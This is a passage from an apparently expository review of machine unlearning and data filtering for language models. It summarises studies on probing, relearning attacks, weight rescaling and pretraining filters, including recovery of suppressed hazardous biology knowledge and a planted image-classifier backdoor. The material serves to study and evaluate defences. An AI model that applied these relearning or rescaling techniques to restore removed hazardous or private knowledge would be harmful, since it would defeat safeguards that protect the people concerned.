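Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore use retrained models as the standard for probes too. A network that has never been trained on a 3 can still separate threes from other digits to some extent, since it has learned about curves and strokes, so a probe score of zero is the wrong target. They train several models without the forget set, each from a different random start, and calculate for each layer

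ProbeGap = |probe score of unlearned model − average probe score of retrained models|.

They also report the range of the retrained models' scores. A model that scores above this range probably retains hidden information that it should have lost. A model that scores below it has lost more than retraining would remove, which can itself reveal that someone requested a deletion. In the digit experiment, no approximate method scored within the range on every probe.

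Their most relevant experiment for derivative texts involves a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an image classifier give the attacker's chosen answer. They planted it by altering 1% of the training images, then assumed that the defender had found only a tenth of these. Retraining without the known images left the trigger working 76% to 100% of the time, because the model still learned it from the other altered images, which play the same part as Feld's four restatements. A simple edit to one layer cut this to between 1.5% and 7.8%, so the edited model's outputs looked far better than the retrained one's. But probes showed that the layers below the edit still encoded the trigger.

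In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) also measure how similar each deleted record's activations are in the unlearned model and a retrained model. They average these similarities and subtract the median similarity for retained records, so a score of zero means that the deleted records match as well as the retained ones. They tested four unlearning methods on ten small datasets, deleting 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. On average, all four methods passed the output tests, but the internal score was significantly below zero in 10 of the 12 combinations of method and deletion size.

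This result is weaker than readers are likely to think. The models were tiny classifiers for tabular data, and the gaps ranged from 0.0008 to 0.0047 on a scale where 1 means identical direction. The gaps also depend on the choice of baseline. In a second statistical test, all 12 combinations were significant when Cosma and Finke subtracted the median, but only three were when they subtracted the mean, and five changed sign. They say they have not shown an exploitable risk for a classifier whose users get only its outputs.

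Because retraining takes so much compute, Cosma and Finke offer a second score that doesn't require it. This score measures whether a deleted record is closer to its nearest retained neighbour than retained records usually are to theirs. A score of 0.5 is typical, and a higher one is supposed to indicate memorisation. On a model trained on faces, the score was between 0.73 and 0.94 before unlearning, and no unlearning method lowered it to 0.5. On a model for clinical notes, it was at most 0.54, so there was little sign of memorisation to begin with.

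Near-copies would inflate this score. The letter and the newspaper article that quotes it should have similar activations in any competent model, including one trained on neither. The letter would then have an unusually close neighbour and a high score, however well the developer had removed it.

Comparing an unlearned model's layers with those of retrained models provides a sensible target and can catch a method that only changes the output. It can't prove that nothing is left, because a probe detects only what it was designed to detect, in the layers tested. It also requires the retrained models that unlearning was supposed to make unnecessary, and a developer who had them could release one instead. In practice, the comparison is useful for validating a method on small models before applying it to a large one, assuming the method behaves the same way at both sizes.

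### Telling the letter from its paraphrases

If a probe finds Feld's diagnosis in an unlearned model, that counts against the availability claim, but it doesn't show that the letter still influences the model. The probe detects a link between a name and an illness, which the model could have learned from the letter, the biography or both. Training on either document adjusts the same weights, and the activations don't show which one the link came from.

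A comparison with document-removed references helps only if the letter made a measurable difference. Suppose the probe scores 0.97 on the original model and between 0.93 and 0.98 on several models retrained without the letter. The original is already within that range, so an unlearned model that scores 0.95 would pass whether the method had removed the letter's contribution or done nothing. The content-removed reference would score much lower, but comparing the unlearned model with it would show only that the knowledge remains.

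An auditor has the best chance of separating the sources by testing for a detail that only the letter contains. If the letter also gave the date of Feld's brain scan and none of the other seven documents mentioned it, a model that produced the right date would almost certainly have learned it from the letter, since a guess at the day within a known year would be right less than 0.3% of the time. The frying-pan question in MUSE works on the same principle. The auditor can test either answers or activations this way, provided a search has confirmed that the detail appears nowhere else in the corpus.

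Failing to find the date would prove much less. The model may have learned the diagnosis from the letter without memorising the date, or the unlearning method may have removed the date and left the diagnosis. None of the internal audits described here tested for a deleted document separately from its paraphrases, so it is unknown how often such unique details survive when the main fact does.

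## Testing a model by training it further

Unlike questions and probes, a relearning test changes the model's weights. The tester trains the unlearned model a little further and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. Suppose a model has stopped naming Feld's illness, then names it again after brief training on text that doesn't mention her. That text can't have supplied the diagnosis, so unless the model is guessing, its weights still held the diagnosis after unlearning.

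The test is useful because an unlearning method may not do what it was designed to do. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classifies gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove knowledge and RMU as one intended to suppress it. It also points to growing evidence that methods intended to remove knowledge often only suppress it.

### What the tester trains on

The argument depends on the training text being unable to teach the answer.

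| Training text | Example in Feld's case | Could it teach her diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| The removed content | Dr Amsel's letter | Yes, directly |
| Related facts | Other patients' illnesses, or other facts about Feld | Yes, if they make the diagnosis easier to guess or deduce |
| Unrelated text | Articles about rivers | No |

Training on the letter would teach the diagnosis to any model, including the content-removed reference, so the tester can only compare how much different models gain from the same training. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes such a comparison, using five samples from the forget set. Models unlearned with two methods that had passed the output tests reached 90% accuracy on the forgotten material sooner than retrained models did. A third method, SCRUB, produced a model that recovered within four or five passes over the samples, but its accuracy on retained material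 was 0%. Recovery speed alone therefore doesn't prove that the content was removed or that it survived.

The risk is harder to notice when the tester trains on related facts. A model that had never learned Feld's diagnosis could deduce it after training on the facts on the hospital's page and in the council minutes. Training on the illnesses of Dr Amsel's other patients is safer, but the model would still learn that many of them have multiple sclerosis, which would make that diagnosis a better guess for Feld.

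Training on unrelated text avoids this problem but may fail to bring back knowledge the model still has. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens because the gradient for a weight in a linear layer is proportional to the activation of the input it multiplies. If that input is inactive while the model processes unrelated text, such as articles about rivers, training hardly changes the weight, and the unlearning method's effect on it remains.

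Chen and colleagues also compared different texts for further training on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They trained each model further on text about retained authors, forgotten authors or both, then measured how much of the removed answers they could extract. The table gives their scores for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over three sizes of forget set.

| Model | Before further training | After retained authors | After forgotten authors | After both |
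|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the forget set | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| FRP | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |

The model in the first row, which was trained without the forget set, barely changed even after training on the forgotten authors, so this amount of training was too small to teach many of the answers. The large increases for the unlearned models must therefore come mostly from knowledge still in their weights.

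During further training, the model unlearned with gradient ascent regained more answers about retained authors than about forgotten ones. Its general usefulness score also rose from 0.199 to 0.598, so gradient ascent had apparently damaged the whole model, and ordinary training repaired the damage and brought the answers back. Chen and colleagues propose FRP, a method that sets to zero the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. It came close to the retrained model on extraction, but its usefulness score before further training was only 0.384, compared with 0.596 for the retrained model.

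### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that uses related facts without teaching the answers. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer only if

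I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information. In words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different. The definition covers only answers that nobody could realistically guess.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another.
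2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Split them at random into two sets, T and V.
4. Train the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.

If the method has only made the model less inclined to state such facts, training on T should reverse that for V as well. If the method has removed the facts, training on T won't enable the model to answer questions about V.

They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Three datasets contained facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from the general knowledge test MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The fourth contained random birth dates for invented people, which they first had to teach the model. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers,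 each tuned so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. The measure is

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after training on T.

For facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on retained material to 25%, the model still recovered most of the years.

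Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so even a model that only guesses has a recovery rate well above zero. If the original model scores 70%, that rate is 36%. A recovery rate of 88% then means an accuracy of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score. Adjusting for guessing makes little difference here, but it matters for the invented birth dates, where gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35%. Deeb and Roger also took a model that had never learned any of the dates and trained it on T, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is about what that model would have. RMU's recovery rate was high even on this dataset.

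They also checked that the test can detect knowledge known to be present. They taught a model birth dates by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten dates fell to 35%, while accuracy on other people's dates, which the model was supposed to keep, was 82%. Training on T quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten dates to 83%.

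A low recovery rate still doesn't prove that the facts were removed. Deeb and Roger point out that if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might not help the model recover V. The test also works poorly for skills, because an ability such as writing code is hard to divide into two halves where learning one doesn't help with the other. Much of what makes hazardous knowledge dangerous is hard to divide for the same reason.

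### When other documents state the removed facts

Deeb and Roger require that nobody could feasibly guess a fact in V from the facts in T, the other facts in V and the rest of the training data combined. Otherwise, a correct answer might not come from the memory the method was supposed to remove. Derivative texts break this condition. If Feld's diagnosis is in V and the biography is still in the corpus, anyone could find the answer there, and a model could learn it from there during training.

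The strict definition leads to the same conclusion. If Feld had migraine instead of multiple sclerosis, the biography and the blog post would mention migraine, and a model trained on them would have different weights. The document-removed reference therefore contains information about her illness, so even exact unlearning of the letter fails the zero-information criterion. The content-removed reference meets it. The criterion is right for the availability claim but can't be used to judge the influence claim.

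The same applies to the 88% figure. The high recovery rate shows that the model still contained the years, but not that any particular document still influenced the weights. The founding year of the World Health Organization, for example, is on many web pages, and Llama's training data must include a good number of them. A model retrained without a few of those pages would have contained the year too.

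Two of the methods seemed to remove only the invented birth dates, which were also the only facts in the study that couldn't have been restated elsewhere on the web. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. But facts from pretraining also tend to appear in many more documents, which may make them harder to remove. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

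### Sentence form and topic

Sometimes removed knowledge returns after training on harmless text that doesn't contain it, which researchers call benign relearning. Results from the BLUR benchmark had suggested that text on the same topic as the forgotten material restores the most. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two flaws in that comparison. The training sets differed in size, so some models received more training steps, and recovery rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured. When they gave each set the same number of steps and compared the best scores, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters.

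They then tested the effects of topic and sentence form separately on TOFU. The model had to forget the full names of certain authors, and they tested it by giving an author's place and date of birth and asking for the name. One set for further training contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions that asked for full names in the same form as the test, but for different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same authors restored none of the names, while training on the same kind of question restored them within a few steps.

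This is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, because questions about other authors can't teach the model the missing names. The questions about the same authors contained both the names and the birthplaces, but training on them still didn't get the model to give the names as answers.

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name. During unlearning, the loss on the template rose faster than the loss on the name. In Feld's case, a method might mostly suppress the phrase "has been diagnosed with". Training on a sentence about another councillor who "has been diagnosed with asthma" would restore the phrase, and the model could then reveal Feld's illness again.

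The paper's remedy, syntactic diversification, uses a language model to rewrite the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning, so the method has no single template to suppress. The losses on templates and names stayed in balance, and after 50 steps of unlearning, none of the names returned. Forgetting also took fewer steps, so it did less damage. The average score on retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 when unlearning used the original forget set.

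The test of the remedy was easier than the test that exposed the problem. Both used the original name questions as training text. On a scale where 1 means identical strings, those questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the original forget set but only 0.22 to the rewritten one, about the same as the 0.23 for the questions about the same authors, which had failed to restore the names. A harder test would train the model on equally varied questions about other authors. TOFU's questions are also unusually uniform, so the effect may be weaker for documents as varied as a letter, a biography and a forum thread.

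### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a more general explanation of why forgetting reverses. They calculated the principal components of a model's activations on the forget set. These components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly shifted the activations along the dominant components. Further training often reversed more than 90% of that shift, but much less of the shift along the minor components.

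Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the shift along component k that further training reverses:

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² t),

where σₖ² is the variance along the component, t the number of training steps and c a positive constant. If cσₖ²t is 3 for a dominant component, training reverses 95% of the shift. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses only 3%. Dominant components reflect what many texts have in common, so training on T also changes how the model handles V. Sentence templates are a good example of something that many texts share, so this account fits the findings about sentence form.

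Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain layers perpendicular to the original ones. They also used CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the gradients. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on V, in per cent, before and after training on T.

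| Method | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after | Years, before | Years, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 30.8 | 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 27.0 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 68.4% on years. The best combination kept accuracy close to guessing after further training and hardly affected MMLU scores. On cybersecurity, MCU alone made little difference, and CIR produced most of the improvement. But both techniques avoid dominant directions, so the result still supports the explanation. Removing intermediate or random components instead of dominant ones also worked less well.

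However, these low scores may partly reflect the blind spot that Deeb and Roger described. Xiao and colleagues say the minor components hold information specific to individual samples. A method that concentrates its changes in those components might hide each fact separately, in which case training on T would not bring back V even if the weights still encoded every fact. A low score on V can't rule out such hidden knowledge, though training on unrelated text or reading the activations might reveal it.

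*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) also suggests that recovery isn't always a reversal of unlearning. It studies a much smaller model, simple enough for researchers to identify how it encodes each rule it has learned. Erased knowledge returned even after training on unrelated rules, and the measurements fit another explanation better than direct reversal. It is unclear whether this carries over to language models.

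### Training on the forget set

In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) tested unlearning by training further on the removed content itself. Their method, also called BLADE, makes the model uncertain about each token in the forget set and stops once the model is uncertain enough. It did very well on output tests, and on TOFU the 1-billion-parameter model gave the removed answers an average probability of at most 0.015. But after one pass of further training on the forget set, BLADE's overall score fell by 69% on average, compared with 61% for PDU, a rival method.

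The overall score is the harmonic mean of the model's general usefulness, one minus the probability of the removed answers, and one minus the word overlap with them, so neither percentage is a recovery rate. If usefulness stayed at 0.6, a fall from 0.80 to 0.25 would mean both the probability and the overlap had risen to about 0.81. The training text contained the answers, so the model may have learned some of them from that text. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used a single random seed and did not report how a retrained model scored after the same training.

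BLADE's design is better evidence that the knowledge remained. It freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues mention as an advantage that switching these matrices off restores the original model. If a developer released the matrices as a separate file, anyone could recover Feld's diagnosis without any training.

### Four models after the same training

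In the clinic case, a recovery figure needs two comparisons, because the unlearned model could have learned the diagnosis from the letter or from the other documents. Suppose the leak contained 200 letters like Dr Amsel's, all from her clinic, and other documents restate or imply each patient's illness, as they do for Feld. An auditor puts half the patients in T and half, including Feld, in V, trains four models on the illnesses of the patients in T, then asks each model to name the illness of every patient in V. The scores in this table are invented.

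| Model | Correct before training on T | Correct after training on T | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Unlearned, with the letters as the forget set | 10% | 80% | 85% |
| Document-removed reference | 70% | 78% | 83% |
| Content-removed reference | 3% | 15% | 16% |

The content-removed reference improved by 12 points even though it had no information about the patients in V. It learned from T that multiple sclerosis is common at this clinic, so its predictions became more accurate. The 12-point gain measures the effect of training on T.

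The unlearned model improved by 70 points. Subtracting the 12 points leaves roughly 58 points of hidden knowledge, meaning illnesses that the weights still encoded but the model had stopped naming. The availability claim was therefore false, although the output claim might have held before the training.

The document-removed reference was never trained on the letters, yet it finished 63 points above the content-removed reference. The whole difference comes from documents that restate or imply the illnesses. The unlearned model finished only 2 points above the document-removed reference, so those other documents could account for nearly all the knowledge it recovered.

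Now suppose that restatements were rarer and the document-removed reference had finished at 40%, with the other three models unchanged. The unlearned model would still have a recovery rate of 85%, but it would finish 40 points above a model retrained without the letters. That gap would be good evidence that the method had left knowledge from the letters in the weights. The two situations can't be told apart by recovery rate alone. For hazardous knowledge, where the source hardly matters, the comparison with the content-removed reference is more important.

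A gap of 2 points doesn't establish the influence claim either. In the table, the original model finished only 16 points above the document-removed reference, so the letters could have made only a small difference. With 100 patients in V, chance could easily produce a gap of about 11 points between two equally knowledgeable models.

Retraining adds further variation. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small models made-up facts and trained reference models without them. When they repeated the reference training, the loss on a removed fact shifted by more than 0.93 nats (a factor of about 2.5 in probability) in a tenth of cases. An auditor therefore needs several retrained models of each kind to know how large a gap is meaningful.

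Yang and Yeung also show why a fixed pass mark is risky. In one test for lasting damage from unlearning, they taught the removed facts to a model again and checked whether its behaviour on other text matched that of the original. The retrained reference met their fixed threshold in only 7 of 45 cases, even though it had never undergone unlearning. They also found that models that closely matched the reference on the wordings used in training often still retained the facts in other wordings, so the auditor should ask about V in wordings that the unlearning method didn't use.

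A low score after further training can also mean that the model is broken. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), further training raised the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU by 27 percentage points on hazardous-knowledge questions. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little, and an auditor who didn't test their other abilities could mistake this for successful removal.

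Finally, an average over V may not apply to Feld. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that a measurement taken before further training can predict how much a model will recover overall, but not which facts will return. One possible reason is that unlearning disables a pathway the model uses to retrieve many facts, and the details of the later training determine which return. If Feld's diagnosis didn't return in one run, the auditor would have to repeat the test with other patients in T before treating the result as evidence about her.

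## Filtering the corpus and training a new model

Nobody can produce a perfect content-removed reference, because no search finds every text that restates or implies a fact. The nearest practical substitute is a model trained from scratch on a corpus after a filter has deleted as much of the content as it can find. This model never learned most of the content, so the developer doesn't have to train it to withhold it. But filters make mistakes, so someone still has to check what the new model learned from the remaining text.

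### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on an ordinary corpus and some on filtered versions of it. Each training run used 550 billion tokens, 500 billion from a public web corpus and 50 billion in a final stage with more instructional and specialised text. They designed the filters to remove hazardous biology, using the biology questions in WMDP as a proxy for it.

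The full filter has two stages. In the first, a language model listed the key terms in 24,453 biology documents collected for WMDP. A simple program then searched every document in the corpus for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was 91.58% of the main corpus. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated how likely each of the other documents was to contain hazardous content. The classifier needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the model because it had so few documents to process.

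The "strong" filter deleted every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36% of those in the final stage. The "weak" filter filtered the main corpus the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

A similar rule for Feld might delete every document that contains both "Feld" and "sclerosis". It would catch the letter, the newspaper article and probably the biography and the forum thread. It would miss the hospital's page and the council minutes, each of which contains only one of the two words. Deleting every document with either word would catch those too, but the new model would know almost nothing about multiple sclerosis.

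### What the filtered models had learned

Simple guessing strategies work well on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so they made two stricter versions. One drops the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the alternatives.

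On the second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with Circuit Breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text produces activations perpendicular to the original ones. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology.

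A low score is better evidence that knowledge is absent from a filtered model than from an unlearned one. After NPO, a low score may only mean that the model's answers were suppressed, whereas the filtered models' training never penalised correct answers. Still, a low average over a thousand questions can't show that a model has learned none of the answers.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote documents full of false biology, expecting that training on them would lower the filtered models' scores further. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the scores instead. False statements shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. An auditor who sees a score rise after training on related text therefore can't assume that the model has regained the removed facts.

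### Further training and supplied text

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on the 24,453 biology documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. But the documents were the kind of content the filter had removed, so the result mainly measures how quickly the filtered models learn such content.

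In a second test, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. Circuit Breaking soon stopped working and the hazardous knowledge came back, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. This is stronger evidence than the first test that the filtered models lack the knowledge, because the same training exposed hidden knowledge in the Circuit Breaking models.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding Circuit Breaking made them much worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

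### Equal outputs, unequal learning speeds

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that slow relearning does not, in general, prove that a model had nothing to recover. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works that argue otherwise.

Their simplest example is a model with two weights, a and b, that outputs abx, where the input x is either 1 or −1. The task is to output x. One version starts with a = 0 and b = 1, and another starts with both weights at zero. Both output zero for every input, so their outputs are indistinguishable and contain no information about the correct answer. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its gradient with respect to a is b(ab − 1). In the first version this gradient is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then outputs x exactly. In the second version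 the gradients for both weights are zero, so the model never learns. If b started at 0.1 and a at zero, the first step would move the output only to 0.01x.

The weights of large models can similarly be rescaled without changing the outputs. Attention layers take dot products between pairs of vectors called queries and keys. Multiplying all the query weights by α and dividing all the key weights by α leaves every dot product, and therefore every output, the same. But plain gradient descent then acts as if the step size were α² times smaller for the query weights and α² times larger for the key weights, which is a factor of 64 when α = 8. Rosati and colleagues made six such versions of a 14-million-parameter model and taught each one the same 128 random associations. The versions started with identical outputs but took between 865 and 1,825 steps to learn the associations.

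Rescaling the weights is reversible, so it leaves their mutual information with the removed data unchanged. If one version of the model meets the zero-information criterion that Deeb and Roger proposed, every rescaled version does too, however fast it learns. The criterion is still a sensible definition of removal, but meeting it doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

Slow relearning doesn't prove that the removed content is gone either. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small language model, BERT-Tiny, to recognise two categories of news story, then applied an unlearning method. The unlearned model needed 252 steps on average to relearn the categories. A copy never trained on this task needed only 75, but it was much worse at recognising other categories, so the two models didn't start out equally capable. In one run, rescaling the unlearned model cut its relearning time from 280 steps to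 25.

### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues applied the same rescaling to the unfiltered and strong-filter models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained each on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps and tested it on 100 others. The table gives the median number of steps and averages over three runs for the other measures.

| Model | α | Steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final score on training questions | Final score on test questions |
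|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Setting α = 8 made the filtered model learn the training questions as quickly as the unfiltered one. Setting α = 1/24 made the unfiltered model learn them more slowly than the filtered model as released. Which model learned faster therefore depended on a change that takes one pass over some of the weights and doesn't alter any answers.

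In the paper's introduction, Rosati and colleagues go further and suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once scaling is considered, but their experiment doesn't support that. They chose a scaling that sped up the filtered model, but the only one they tried on the unfiltered model slowed it down. An attacker would look for the fastest scaling for each model, and the unfiltered model might then have been faster again. The rescaled filtered model also scored six points lower on the test questions, although 100 questions are too few to tell whether that gap is real.

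The attack was also much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, with about a thousand multiple-choice questions as training data. It used plain gradient descent, and other training algorithms respond differently to rescaling. The questions came from the full public set, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to pick the longest answer. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training.

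Even so, the criticism removes one argument that the knowledge is absent. The 10,000 steps measure how much work one attack took on one set of weights, and an attacker who rescales the weights first might need fewer. The result with Wikipedia text is also less certain than it looked, since it too depends on how the weights respond to training. Rapid recovery after such training would still show that the knowledge was present.

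The chance-level scores are unaffected, because O'Brien and colleagues measured them before any further training and rescaling doesn't change a model's answers. The evidence that a filtered model lacks the content is those scores and the record of what the filter deleted.

### What missed documents do

A low test score doesn't rule out that a model retains some information about the removed content. Rosati and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight, starting at zero. Suppose training moves the weight halfway towards a secret value of either 1 or −1, and ten harmless examples then each halve it. The weight ends at about 0.0005 or −0.0005, so the output is almost zero, but its sign still reveals the secret value. Similarly, a document that a filter missed could leave a trace too faint to affect a test score.

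A filter will miss many documents in a large corpus. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. In a corpus with a million hazardous documents, it would miss 20,000 and flag about 1.25 million harmless ones. These figures don't apply to the strong filter, which uses a keyword rule.

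Shilov and colleagues designed a training method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), that should reduce the effect of unwanted documents that the labelling misses. It reserves a small part of every layer for unwanted content. Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. Unwanted text that the labelling missed can change any weight, but it mostly changes the reserved ones, apparently because they already handle similar text.

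To find out how much still reaches the other weights, Shilov and colleagues define

leakage = openly trained tokens that would produce the same knowledge / unwanted tokens that the labelling missed.

They measure knowledge by the loss on unwanted text. For the numerator, they train ordinary models on all the wanted text plus various known amounts of unwanted text to find the loss each amount produces.

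In one experiment, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted content. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they set the reserved weights to zero, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.0067, which means that, on average, 149 unlabelled tokens had the same effect as one token in ordinary training.

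Leakage is 1 by definition for plain filtering, because missed text stays in the training data. If a filter misses the blog post about Feld, the new model trains on it just as the old one did, but possibly without the other documents that made it redundant.

With up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02, and smaller models leaked more. This was the largest model tested for leakage, but it was about a hundred times smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. The measure also averages over a whole language, so it could be very low even if the model had learned one sensitive sentence perfectly. Shilov and colleagues could calculate leakage only because they had hidden the labels themselves, whereas a developer with a real corpus doesn't know how many tokens the filter missed.

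They also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter deleted articles labelled as biology, and a strict one also deleted medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to match each result, and a negative figure means it would need more.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
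|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Deleting the related subjects barely reduced what the model learned about biology, but it greatly reduced what the model learned about those subjects. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because they spent the saved training steps on other articles. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, but it also somewhat weakened the model's knowledge of everything else.

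### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Unwanted content often appears in a few words of an otherwise useful document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases in a few of its English training documents. They therefore built a classifier that labels individual tokens, using the words on both sides as context.

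They tested two ways of using the labels. Loss masking keeps the unwanted tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal skips that training too, but replaces the tokens with a marker. In Feld's case, removal could hide the line about the Thursday clinic and keep the rest of the council minutes. Loss masking would be riskier, because if the forum thread named her illness and then discussed a drug she takes, the model could still learn to associate her with the drug.

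Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering only slightly reduced their knowledge of biology.

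Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. Shilov and colleagues expect filtering to work less well as models grow, citing evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant. If that is also true of documents that a filter misses, larger models would need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford's evidence is more direct, but they tested models only up to 1.8 billion parameters. They accept that the trend could reverse once models can learn a skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

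When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate by deleting more text, but it also makes the model worse at other subjects.

A simple probe could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in a large filtered model as in an unfiltered one, but it did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A probe that detects a topic therefore doesn't show that the model has learned much about it.

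### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with suppression. They rank documents by medical content and remove the highest-ranked ones, which make up 20% of the corpus. They then train on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

To test resistance, they trained each model further on medical research papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took. They applied RMU to models already trained on the filtered corpus.

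| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 2.09 |

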